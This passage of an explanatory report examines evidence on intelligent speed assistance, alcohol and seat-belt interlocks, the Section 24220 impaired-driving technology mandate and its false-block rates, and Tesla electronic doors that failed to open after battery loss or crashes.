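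The ISA vehicles spent 3.17% of this time more than 11 mph over the limit before activation and 1.14% afterwards, a fall of 64%. In the control group the share rose slightly, from 3.13% to 3.43%, so a change in the weather or the traffic is unlikely to explain the fall. The 64% figure compares the time the ISA vehicles spent above that threshold with their own earlier record, but Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”* describes it as a fall in speeding incidents compared with control groups.

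Time spent speeding by less than 11 mph did not change. The device did nothing at those speeds, which suggests that drivers had not become more careful in general and drove much as before until the accelerator stopped responding. Some faster speeding remained because a vehicle can still coast downhill, a driver can press the override, and the device does not brake, so a car entering a lower limit takes time to slow down.

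The benefit was smallest on slower streets, where pedestrians are most likely to be. The share of time above the threshold fell by 50% on streets with a 25 mph limit, compared with 82% on roads with a 50 mph limit. Drivers seldom exceeded the threshold on slower streets to begin with, but the fixed 11 mph margin also allowed proportionally more speeding there. In a 20 mph zone, a driver could reach 31 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle needs about 2.4 times as much distance to brake from 31 mph as from 20. Going 61 mph on a 50 mph road increases braking distance by only about half. The Volpe team suggested testing a 20% margin, which would lower the cap in a 20 mph zone to 24 mph.

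The device also made mistakes on New York's stacked and parallel roads. It sometimes applied a service road's limit to a vehicle on the faster road beside it, which could leave the driver much slower than the surrounding traffic. City staff corrected the map by hand in the worst places. Elsewhere, a driver slowed by mistake had to press the button, and Young and colleagues had doubted that anyone in trouble would have time to do so. The 11 mph margin probably made these mistaken slowdowns rarer, since it gave a driver keeping to the true limit some room before a wrong one took effect. The evaluation does not report how often drivers pressed the button or whether a mistaken slowdown ever put one in danger.

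### From less speeding to fewer crashes

The trial also did not count crashes. Serious crashes are rare enough that 270 vehicles over 60 days would be unlikely to produce a useful comparison. The argument that ISA saves lives therefore also depends on evidence that lower speeds reduce injuries. That link is well supported in general. ETSC, for example, estimates that a pedestrian is five times as likely to survive a collision at 30 km/h as at 50 km/h. But the number of deaths a particular device prevents depends on who uses it, on which roads, and how often it is wrong.

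Forecasts of how many road deaths ISA would prevent vary widely. Yahoodik and colleagues cite PROSPER, a European research project that modelled six countries and projected 19% to 28% fewer deaths if adoption were left to the market, and 26% to 50% fewer if governments required ISA. A Dutch study estimated 21% fewer deaths. These projections assume that large numbers of vehicles have the technology, and drivers who switch it off would reduce the benefit.

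The New York drivers also differed from most people who buy a car. They drove vehicles that their employer owned and tracked in real time, and even before the device came on, they broke the limit by more than 11 mph only about 3% of the time. The city did not assign vehicles to the two groups at random, and the groups were imperfectly matched. Its homeless services department, for instance, supplied 41 of the ISA vehicles but only eight of the controls. The report was prepared for the city department that ran the programme, and one of its authors worked there. The 64% fall still doesn't look like chance, but it might well be smaller among private owners who could switch the device off.

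Transport for London found a similar effect on two bus routes, though these drivers are also professionals. The share of time that buses with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on the other.

Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, collected accounts from 13 fleets and six other organisations with experience of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) that limits a vehicle's speed. Speeding fell across the fleets, and most also reported other gains, such as less frequent hard braking. Managers said that drivers worried at first about privacy and losing control, but accepted the devices more as they used them. Several fleets had better safety scores, which can affect their insurance costs. These organisations chose ISA and had reasons to want it to work,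 so their accounts are better evidence of how to run such a scheme than of how much it achieves.

The fleets complained most about wrong speed limits, particularly on slip roads and at roadworks, where the limit changes. Most said errors were corrected within a day, and sometimes within 15 minutes. A fleet manager can ring the supplier, but a private driver whose car misreads the same junction every morning may have to wait for the manufacturer's next map. European rules require map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years apart from incidental costs such as data or travel to a dealer.

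### Why a car can pass the test and still annoy its driver

In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for more than three weeks and about 4,500 miles to see how often they displayed the right speed limit. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results. Thatcham scored each car by the share of the distance over which the display was correct, which is the European measure, and by the share of speed-limit changes the car got right. The last column below applies the second score to an imaginary hour in which the limit changes 40 times.

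| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Wrong readings in 40 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | about 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 7 |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | about 10 |

Both scores can be right because one measures distance and the other counts changes of limit. A long stretch of motorway adds many miles to the first but only one change to the second. A village with three changes in a mile hardly affects the distance score, even if the car gets all three wrong.

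Suppose the MG covers 40 miles in an hour. A distance score of 91.3% means its display is wrong for about 3.5 miles, or a little over five minutes. Spread over ten errors, that averages about a third of a mile, or 30 seconds, per error. An official who measures by distance would find the display right for more than nine-tenths of the trip, but the driver is more likely to remember that it was wrong every six minutes.

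A misread speed limit can cause a false alarm only if the reading is too low and the driver is exceeding it. If the reading is too high, the system may fail to warn a speeding driver, or fail to slow the car if it also controls speed. Errors have greater consequences in a car that adjusts its speed to match the reading. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5 mph and 100 mph, and Thatcham warned that a car whose cruise control follows such a reading could brake or accelerate sharply. The size of the error also matters. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, said that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but much larger errors.

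The European approval test is a 400 km (about 250-mile) drive on public roads, with at least a quarter of the distance in each of three settings: towns, country roads, and motorways or similar roads. The car must identify the speed limit correctly for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance in each setting. The manufacturer has a say in the route. A separate test checks whether the car responds within two seconds of passing a sign, but it can use as few as three numbered signs and three without numbers, all undamaged and in clear view, whereas signs on ordinary roads can be damaged or obscured.

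Al-Ani suggested that cars should have to get at least 90% of changes right. Only the BMW would have passed, and he did not think even that was good enough. Three cars on British roads cannot represent every system on sale, and Thatcham estimated that their systems make up only 10% of those in new cars. Still, the MG shows that a system can meet the legal standard for distance and misread a quarter of the changes. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP's engineers used to check ISA over 60 miles of mixed roads and will now cover about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

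### Who switches it off

Al-Ani told Auto Express that errors like these are "exactly why" people turn ISA off, but survey evidence only partly supports him. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners in January 2025 and found that 46% of those with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time. It was the most commonly disabled of five driver aids, ahead of lane-keeping at 42% and emergency braking at 34%. But most people who disabled speed assistance said they did so because they did not need it, whereas half of those who turned off lane-keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

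Some people may feel no need for ISA because they no longer trust it. Which? had received hundreds of complaints about driver aids in the previous year, including one from a 75-year-old whose Hyundai showed a limit of 80 in a 30 mph zone. Others probably drive within the limit and get little from a reminder, and some speed and don't want to be warned. The survey does not distinguish between these groups. The 46% also includes people who switched the system off only occasionally, so it does not mean that ISA is off for nearly half of all driving.

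Public acceptance drops only moderately when a car intervenes to limit speed instead of just warning the driver. Yahoodik and colleagues cite an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of 1,802 Americans, in which 64% found a warning acceptable, 50% an accelerator pedal that resists, and 51.5% a system that prevents the car from accelerating past the limit. Most respondents had never used any of these systems, and people who often sped were less willing to accept them than those who rarely did.

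If the people who speed most are also the quickest to switch off voluntary ISA, it will do least for the drivers who cause most concern, however accurate the maps become. Better accuracy should help drivers who keep to the limit and are tired of false alarms, but those who want to speed may find a correct warning as unwelcome as a false one.

### Limiters for repeat offenders

Several American legislatures no longer let drivers with bad records choose whether to have their speed capped. A crash that killed nine people did much to prompt the idea. The driver, who had a history of speeding, ran a red light at 103 mph on local streets. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) could prevent similar crashes, and recommended fitting every new vehicle in the country with a system that either warns the driver or intervenes. In 2024 California's legislature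 passed a bill to require speed warnings on new vehicles from 2030, but it did not become law.

Rules for individual offenders have got further. In February 2024 the District of Columbia passed the first American law of this kind, covering drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving. New York State followed in 2026 with the Stop Super Speeders Act. According to Global NCAP, an organisation that campaigns for safer cars, the law requires drivers caught speeding 16 times within 12 months in New York City to install a device that stops the car from exceeding the posted limit by more than a small margin. They must keep it for at least 12 months, rising to 24 for a second offence within ten years and 36 for a third within 15 years. After a fourth offence, they must keep it indefinitely. Drivers who do not comply risk losing their vehicle's registration.

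Sixteen speeding tickets in a year is a high threshold. An earlier bill in the state senate would have required a limiter after six. The higher number makes it hard to argue that the law catches people for a moment's inattention, but it also means that a driver who gets a ticket every month doesn't need a limiter.

Global NCAP reports that a Virginia law due to take effect in July 2026 will let judges order a speed limiter for people who drive faster than 100 mph. Starting in 2029, Washington State will let some reckless drivers who have lost the right to drive regain it if they install a limiter. In Britain the idea is still a proposal. Jervis (2026), in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*, reports that campaigners want limiters for repeat offenders, and that more than 270,000 people there were caught in a single year doing over 40 mph in 30 mph zones.

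The most direct evidence for these laws comes from a second part of the New York City trial. Yahoodik and colleagues followed 130 municipal vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts, and found that the share of time they spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49% after ISA was turned on. Speeding by smaller amounts rose slightly. The study compared only the 30 days before activation with the 30 days after, and had no control group. Vehicles chosen for an unusually bad record often improve somewhat anyway because a bad spell ends, so ISA may not have caused the whole fall.

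A court-ordered limiter also has to work without a fleet manager. The city could track and inspect its vehicles, and managers could remotely tighten a device's settings if a driver misused the override. Carmakers can also restrict cars they have already sold, as Xiaomi did when it capped one model's engine power through an update. A private offender has more reason than a city employee to tamper with the device and fewer people watching. The limiter is also fitted to one car, so somebody with 16 violations can avoid it by borrowing another car that doesn't have one.

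## Can a car judge that its driver is unfit to drive?

Unlike speed limiters, which respond to what a car is doing, some limits depend on the state of the driver and can stop a trip before it begins. In the 1970s the United States required such a limit on nearly every new car, and the public reaction led to restrictions on the country's safety regulator that lasted for decades.

### The seat-belt interlock

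From 15 August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle safety standards, required an ignition interlock on 1974 model-year cars. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches. People had silenced the belt reminders in earlier cars by fastening the belt behind the seat or knotting it so that it could not wind back. The interlock's supporters expected it to end both tricks.

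More than 60% of American drivers still did not wear seat belts, according to an editorial from the period in Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. The editorial warned of "overkill" and an invasion of privacy and free choice. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who co-wrote a history of car safety regulation, said that Congress received more letters about the seat-belt interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him.

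Congress responded with the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974, which barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers. In February of that year, NHTSA (1974) had told an enquirer that dealers could not disconnect an interlock as part of a sale. That November, it replied to a senator that it had no regulations on disconnecting them.

The 1974 law only stopped the regulator from requiring interlocks, though Insurance Journal's *Car Makers Offered Relaxed Regulation for Installing Ignition Lock* (2013) describes it as a ban on installing them. A 2012 law let NHTSA consider giving carmakers credit in crash-test rules if they fitted interlocks voluntarily. By then 86% of Americans wore belts, up from 28% when the agency first proposed the interlock, so most of the gain had come by other means, such as state laws. Interlocks stayed unpopular, and The Day's *Seat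 belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a survey in which more than 80% of people favoured stronger reminders and 32% favoured an ignition interlock.

The complaint about free choice was persuasive largely because a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it. The complaint is weaker when applied to stopping drunk drivers, because they endanger other people. However, a switch in a seat belt buckle cannot detect whether a driver is drunk.

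### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

Many American states require people convicted of drink-driving to fit an alcohol interlock. The driver blows into a mouthpiece, the device estimates blood alcohol concentration, and the car starts only if the result is below a set level. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* gives that level as 0.025%, less than a third of the 0.08% at which most states treat a driver as drunk. Because a sober friend could blow into the device before the trip, the driver must also give samples on the road. According to *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, the device warns that the engine will switch off unless the driver gives a clean sample within a stated time, which is long enough to find a safe place to stop.

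These devices appear to work well while they are in the car. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a review for an American public-health task force, found that across 13 studies, offenders with interlocks had re-arrest rates a median of 67% lower than comparison groups. But the offenders with interlocks tended to be older and richer, which might make them less likely to reoffend, though they also drove more and had worse records. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, an assessment of earlier reviews, rated the evidence only "possibly beneficial" because of such weaknesses in the studies. A randomised trial, which largely avoids these weaknesses, found a similar effect, with a reoffending rate 64% lower among offenders with an interlock than among those without one.

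It is less clear whether the benefit lasts after the interlock is removed. Older reviews found that reoffending returned to the level of drivers who had never had one, but WSIPP's *Ignition interlock devices for alcohol related offenses*, an analysis for Washington State, found that the effect shrank by 38%. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* describes two later studies in which the benefit lasted. In one, from Nova Scotia, the programme included compulsory treatment, and everyone in the comparison group had turned down an interlock, so the device may not have caused the lasting benefit.

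A Canadian study may explain why the benefit can fade. Researchers tested the blood, hair and urine of 300 offenders when the interlock was installed and again when it was removed. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* reports that the offenders arranged their drinking to avoid being locked out, but drank as much as before. Once the interlock was removed, they had to keep their drinking separate from their driving without its help.

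When courts let offenders choose between an interlock and a suspended licence, fewer than 10% chose the interlock. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* concludes that most apparently preferred to drive while suspended. Like a court-ordered speed limiter, an interlock also doesn't stop an offender from driving a borrowed car. Both problems would disappear if every car could detect a drunk driver.

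### What Section 24220 requires

In November 2021, Congress told NHTSA to write a standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles, under Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the law's definition. A system may monitor the driver's performance and identify possible impairment, detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or do both. In every case it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It must also be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without any direct action by the people in the car, so a device that somebody has to blow into does not qualify.

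The law gave NHTSA until 15 November 2024 to issue the rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. In January 2024 the agency published a request for information, which drew more than 3,000 comments. It has not yet proposed a rule. In October 2026, The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a critical column, found that the government's regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the pre-proposal stage. Carmakers would have two to three years to comply with a final rule, so even one issued at the end of 2027 would not affect new cars until about the end of 2029. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both aim to correct social media posts that said kill switches would arrive much sooner.

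NHTSA says the technology is not ready. An older statute, the Safety Act, requires any vehicle standard to be practicable and to state its tests objectively enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a car will pass. Those requirements are difficult to meet when the car must detect a drunk person. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, so that a laboratory can repeat the same exhalation many times. But no production vehicle has a passive breath or touch sensor to test this way.

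Section 24220 requires equipment that acts inside the vehicle, on the vehicle's own readings, and gives the government no way to switch off a car. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal article that raises privacy concerns, no federal agency could log in to a car and disable it. The Blaze's column also accepts that the law creates no remote control for the police. "Kill switch" is a misleading name for the mandate. But the car itself could still block its driver from driving, and the law does not say how the driver could challenge or override the block.

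### Breath, touch and camera

Breath sensors measure alcohol directly. Since 2008, NHTSA and a carmakers' safety group have been developing a sensor for the dashboard or door that would read the driver's breath without a mouthpiece. Several states have put versions in their own vehicles for testing, but the driver still has to breathe towards the sensor. A passive version has to work with whatever air reaches it, which may include a drunk passenger's breath.

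Touch sensors would also measure alcohol. NHTSA's 2023 request for comments, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, describes a sensor that shines light into the skin and calculates BAC from how much of certain wavelengths the tissue absorbs. Designers could build it into the start button so that it tests the person starting the car, but a sober passenger could still press the button for a drunk driver.

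Camera systems instead check the movement of the driver's eyes, eyelids and head for signs of impairment. Software can combine these signs with data from the car, such as how much it wanders in its lane. Many new cars already have driver-facing cameras to detect drowsiness and inattention. *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, a briefing from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, says adding alcohol detection to them could take a software update costing only a few dollars per vehicle, compared with an initial $150 to $200 for the breath system. But many conditions look alike on camera. NHTSA points out that a system may struggle to tell alcohol from drowsiness, and the difference affects what the car should do, because an alarm may rouse a drowsy driver but cannot sober up a drunk one.

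In a study published in February 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared how well a camera and police officers could identify drivers impaired by alcohol (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*). The study had 36 adults drive a simulator sober and at four levels of breath alcohol, from 0.055 to 0.100, while a camera recorded their eyes. Police officers watched videos of the same people and looked for signs of impairment.

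They scored the camera and the officers on the probability of correctly picking which of two drivers was above an alcohol threshold when only one was. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At a threshold of 0.05, the camera and the officers both scored 0.75. At 0.08, the camera scored 0.63 and the officers 0.64. The higher threshold was probably harder because it meant separating people just over the limit from people just under it, who had also been drinking.

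A score of 0.75 is far too low for a system that stops people from driving. If the model's readings for drunk and sober drivers followed bell curves of equal width, a setting that caught half the drunk drivers would also flag about one sober driver in six. Eichelberger and colleagues concluded that none of their models would be sufficient for high accuracy without further confirmation. Matching the police is also less impressive because these officers had only video and could not smell anyone's breath or ask them to walk in a straight line.

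However, the camera's eye measurements accounted for 36% of the variation in how much people weaved in their lane, compared with 22% for the officers' observations. The camera may therefore be more useful for detecting bad driving than for estimating alcohol. People with the same amount of alcohol in their blood can drive differently, because regular drinkers can build up tolerance and some people drive badly after drinking very little. According to NHTSA's notice, 2,041 people died in 2020 in crashes in which a driver had some alcohol in their blood but less than the legal limit.

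MADD says that anti-drunk-driving technology already exists, while NHTSA says it has found nothing on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Both can be true. Suppliers have announced camera systems that respond to signs of drinking, and these may be good enough to trigger a warning. But the law requires a system that can restrict the car, and mistakenly restricting a sober driver's car is much more serious than giving an unnecessary warning.

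### How many sober drivers would a car turn away?

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA compares this with a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has an impaired driver, so a system in every car would have to detect a rare event.

Suppose the system is right 99.9% of the time, for impaired and sober drivers alike. It would block about 126.9 million of the 127 million impaired trips and miss 127,000. It would also wrongly block one in a thousand of the 226.9 billion sober trips, or about 227 million. The driver would therefore be sober in about 64% of the 354 million blocked trips.

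False blocks have to become much rarer before a refusal is strong evidence that the driver is impaired. For 99% of blocks to be correct, there can be only about 1.3 million false blocks a year, or one in 177,000 sober trips. In the table, the share of impaired drivers caught stays at 99.9% and only the rate of false blocks changes. The last column is for a sober person who drives twice a day.

| False blocks per sober trip | False blocks a year | Share of blocks that are correct | Average time between false blocks |
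|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 36% | 16 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 85% | 14 years |
| 1 in 177,000 | 1.3 million | 99% | about 240 years |

NHTSA's own estimate is lower. In its report, the agency says that 99.9% accuracy "could result in millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false and missed blocks, but it does not show how it got that figure. Simple multiplication gives that range only if the error rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The carmakers' trade association also seems to have been cautious. It told regulators in 2024 that a false block on one trip in 10,000 could affect thousands of sober drivers a day, but at 227 billion trips a year, that rate would give about 62,000 a day.

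The result also depends on the number of impaired trips, which nobody can count directly. If there were twice as many, 53% of blocks would be correct instead of 36%, but cars would still stop almost as many sober drivers as drunk ones.

Treating every sober trip as equally likely to produce an error is a bigger simplification. Most of an alcohol sensor's mistakes should involve people who have had a few drinks and are near the limit, since a driver who has drunk nothing is far below 0.08. A camera could misclassify anyone whose eyes or driving look unusual, and it might misclassify the same people repeatedly. A night-shift nurse or a man with a neurological disorder could be locked out every week while most drivers never notice the system.

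Court-ordered interlocks would block far fewer sober drivers for each drunk driver they stop, because convicted drivers are more likely to have been drinking. If one attempt in 20 were over the limit, a device with the same 99.9% accuracy would be correct in 98% of its blocks. A convicted driver who gets a wrong reading can also repeat the breath test, but Section 24220 does not provide a retest for drivers of ordinary cars.

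### Refusing to start and stopping on the road

How a car should respond to a drunk driver depends heavily on whether it is already moving. A parked car is usually safe, like a stopped press. NHTSA said in its 2026 report that preventing movement is probably effective if the system detects alcohol before the trip begins, and in an earlier notice it described a system that would keep the driver from shifting into gear. Once the car is on the road, the agency warns, stopping it in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences". A car stopped on a motorway at night endangers its driver and the people approaching from behind.

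Breath and touch sensors have an advantage because they can give a reading while the car is parked. A camera can examine the driver's eyes then, but it cannot measure how well the person steers until the car is moving. Cameras are the cheapest technology, but they may produce their best evidence when the car has no safe way to act on it.

Alcohol interlocks offer one compromise by giving the driver time to pull over, but a drunk driver stays on the road until they find somewhere to stop. Section 24220 requires only that the system be able to "prevent or limit" operation, which seems to allow milder measures, such as capping the speed or letting the driver finish the trip and then preventing a restart. NHTSA is also studying a dashboard warning light for alcohol impairment.

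Preventing a car from starting can also be dangerous. Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech* quotes Keith Self, a Texas congressman, who asked people to imagine a woman fleeing an attacker in a car that won't start, or an injured farmer whose truck wrongly detects that he is drunk. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody knows how often they would happen. But fear and injury can both change how a person moves and looks, so a camera might be more likely to give a wrong result in an emergency. An emergency override would help such people, but drunk drivers could use it too.

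### The families and the opponents

Rana Abbas Taylor lost her sister, brother-in-law, nephew and two nieces in January 2019, when a driver whose blood alcohol was almost four times the legal limit hit their car in Kentucky. Section 24220 is also called the HALT Drunk Driving Act, after the family. Abbas Taylor told the Associated Press that when manufacturers ask for more time, families hear that more people have to die first. The Independent carried the story as *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*.

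In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that technology to detect drunk drivers would save more than 10,000 lives a year once it was in every car. The estimate assumes that the system rarely misses a drunk driver and that few people find a way round it. Getting it into every car would take many years, because people keep cars for a long time.

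The families have a stronger argument than NHTSA's error rates suggest. Nearly two-thirds of the deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve a driver with a BAC of 0.15 or above, almost twice the legal limit. The driver who killed the Abbas family was at about 0.30. A sensor that cannot separate 0.07 from 0.09 might still reliably recognise drivers this drunk, and a system that blocked only them would block far fewer sober drivers. But Section 24220 requires a system that relies on measuring BAC to work at the legal limit, where NHTSA says errors are still too common.

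Some objections to the law are much better than others. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that cars with a kill switch could "be controlled by the government", but the law does not provide for that. Newsmax's *Brace for Government 'Kill Switch' in Your Next Car* (2026) concedes this point but argues that once every car has the hardware, using it for something else becomes a political decision, not a technical one. MADD's claim that a cheap software update could add alcohol detection to existing cameras gives this argument some support, because another update could presumably change what the cameras detect.

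The article also points out that courts impose interlocks on people after a conviction, whereas Section 24220 would apply to everyone, including people who never drink. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, objects mainly to the lack of any appeal. He asked how a driver could contest the car's decision: "Do you press a button on the dashboard?" The Blaze's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) also quotes his conclusion that the technology is unworkable. His question is a good one, but NHTSA could address it without repealing the law by writing a retest or an override into the rule.

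The two sides also disagree about privacy. MADD says the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share drivers' data, and says it would reject any system that gave the police access. But Mondaq's article points out that the law does not specify who may keep the data either, and that many new cars already send information to their makers and sometimes to insurers.

In January 2026 Massie proposed an amendment to stop NHTSA from spending money on the mandate. The House of Representatives rejected it 268 to 164. Mondaq gives the result as 229 to 201, but its own count of opponents, 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats, adds up to 268. That spring Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, proposed an amendment to repeal the section.

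Opponents then had more success in committee. On 3 June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block implementation of Section 24220 while preserving money for driver safety research (*Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). This did not change the law, because both chambers still had to agree on the spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was drafting its own version in mid-November.

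Some cars will probably detect drunk drivers whatever Congress decides. MADD reports that the supplier Smart Eye expects its alcohol-detecting cameras to be in two Japanese models in 2028. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to count features that address impaired driving towards one of its top safety awards by 2030, and Euro NCAP planned to start giving points for impairment detection in mid-2026. Carmakers that want those ratings can start with a warning, since a sober driver can ignore a mistaken one.

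## What happens when software controls the doors?

In many new cars, getting out depends on a computer, because the usual way to open a door is to press a button that doesn't work without electricity.

### Why some doors should stay shut

Many cars lock their doors automatically once they are moving, partly to keep strangers from opening them at traffic lights. A child lock is stricter. The traditional kind is a small switch on the edge of the rear door that disconnects the inside handle, so a child cannot open the door while the car is moving. The outside handle still works, so a parent can let the child out.

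Doors also have to stay shut in a crash, because people can be thrown out through an open one. Once the car has stopped, the same door may need to open within seconds, perhaps for a stranger who has never seen that model. Unlike a factory press, a car door therefore has no single safe state.

### From the button to the latch

In a conventional car door, the handle uses only the force of the person's hand to pull a rod or cable that lifts a small catch inside the latch. The latch then releases a metal loop on the car's body, and the door opens.

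An electronic car door latch usually has the same catch as a mechanical one, but a motor lifts it. Pressing the button sends a signal to a controller, which may check whether the car is moving and whether a child lock is on. If nothing prevents the door from opening, the controller sends current to the motor.

After someone presses the button, every step in opening the door needs power. Bloomberg Government's *Trapped Tesla Driver's 911 Call* (2026) explains that Teslas have two batteries, a large one that drives the car and a low-voltage one that runs the doors, windows and touchscreen. If the low-voltage battery dies or a crash disables it, the controller cannot respond to the button and the motor cannot lift the catch, so the door stays latched even if the large battery is nearly full. Designers have good reason to keep it latched, because a door that sprang open whenever a battery failed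 would be dangerous on the road, but the car then needs another way to open the door that doesn't use electricity.

The manual release in Tesla's front doors is a lever just ahead of the window switches. *Tesla's Dangerous Doors*, a Bloomberg News investigation by Hull, Chang and Carlson (2025), found from owner's manuals that the Model 3 had no manual release in the back from its launch in 2017 through the 2023 model year. Some Model Ys had none in the back through 2024. In the Model S, the rear releases are cables under the carpet.

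To a passenger, a car door with its child lock on feels the same as one with a dead battery, but the child lock is a limit somebody chose to impose, while the dead battery is a fault. A carmaker can change the software so that the doors unlock after a crash, but software cannot open a door whose controller has no power. If the car has a mechanical release that the passenger cannot find, the passenger is allowed to leave but doesn't know how.

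### Parents outside, children inside

On Halloween in 2024, Dakota Knox buckled her daughter, who was about 18 months old, into the family's Tesla Model 3 and closed the door. The 12-volt battery died almost at once, and she could not open the car. The police did not know how to open it either, and they worried that breaking a window would send glass into the child's face. Knox told Hull and colleagues that Tesla at first said a tow truck would take six to eight hours. Everyone searched Google and YouTube for the emergency releases. After about two hours, the police slid a tool through a slightly open rear window and reached the release on the driver's door.

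On 15 September 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into similar cases, *Electronic door handles become inoperative* (2025), which covers an estimated 174,290 Model Ys from the 2021 model year. Nine owners had complained that they could not open their doors, most commonly when a parent had got out and a child was still in the back. Four of the owners had broken a window to get in, and none reported seeing a low-battery warning beforehand.

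The inquiry concerns opening the doors from outside, because the car has no mechanical way to do this. Tesla's manual describes how to restore power by connecting a separate 12-volt source to two points on the exterior. NHTSA observed that owners may not know about this procedure or have the means to carry it out. It also noted that a child may be unable to work the releases inside, even if the driver knows where they are.

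In a complaint in the regulator's files, from Florida in May 2025, the battery failed after a parent had buckled in the younger child but before buckling in the older one. The door could be opened only because the older child was still free to climb into the front. On the parent's instructions, the child did so and tried the electronic button, which did nothing, and then the mechanical latch, which worked.

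By late October the number of reports had risen to 16, or about one for every 11,000 cars. The true number is probably higher, since many owners who get a door open again never write to a regulator. In its *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for its "intended plan for removing trapped occupants" when the low-voltage supply fails. It also asked for any tests and studies of the problem, and told Tesla to say so explicitly if it had none.

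### What 15 deaths can establish

No American agency publishes a count of people who died because they could not open a car door, so Bloomberg made its own. In December 2025 it reported at least 15 deaths over ten years, in a dozen incidents where occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire.

Jalopnik's *Tesla Door Malfunctions Have Led To 15 Deaths Following Crashes* describes how reporters investigated the crashes. NHTSA gave them a list of electric-car crashes involving fire from 2012 to 2023, and they found later cases themselves. They compared these cases with police statements, court filings, local news and, where available, emergency calls and body-camera footage. They focused on crashes with documented evidence that someone had survived the impact but could not get out.

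This is good evidence that the doors failed people in real fires, but it does not prove that all 15 would have lived if the doors had opened. A person may be too badly hurt to move, a fire may spread too fast, and a bent frame can jam a mechanical door too. Molla, in *Bloomberg analysis finds 15 deaths where Tesla doors wouldn't open*, is more careful than Jalopnik's headline and writes that the doors "may have impeded escape or rescue".

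The evidence is also stronger in some cases than in others. Samuel Tremblett, who was 20, phoned for help from a burning Model Y near Boston in October 2025. According to a lawsuit his mother's lawyers filed, he said, "I can't get out, please help me." He was alive and conscious after the crash, which makes it more plausible that a door he could open would have saved him. In a Wisconsin crash that killed five people, a detective had to infer that they had tried to escape because four of the bodies were in the front seats.

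Even when a victim survives, it can be hard to tell how much the doors contributed to the injuries. In December 2023 a Model Y hit a utility pole in Leesburg, Virginia. Max Walsh, an off-duty firefighter, broke the driver's window and felt for the mechanical release but could not find it. He and a friend pulled the driver out through the window. Airbags had pinned the driver's wife, Susmita Maddi, to her seat, and she suffered third-degree burns to her face before rescuers cut her out. Walsh believes he could have saved both of them from the fire if the doors had opened. Maddi is suing Tesla, which replied that the car met all applicable federal safety standards.

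Bloomberg's figure is a count, so it cannot show whether a person is more likely to die this way in a Tesla than in another car. Comparing the risks would require the number of comparable crashes and a similar search for people who could not escape from other makes, including petrol cars. More than half of the deaths occurred in November 2024 or later, which could reflect the larger number of Teslas on the road by then and a change in how the reporters gathered cases, rather than more dangerous doors. The count may also be too low, because a fire can destroy evidence and kill witnesses.

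A regulator could decide whether to require a visible mechanical release in every car without determining what caused Maddi's injuries, as a court deciding her claim must. The regulator needs to know only that the doors can lose power and that people then fail to find the release. The complaints and Tesla's own manuals provide much of the evidence for both.

### Why the American regulator refused to investigate

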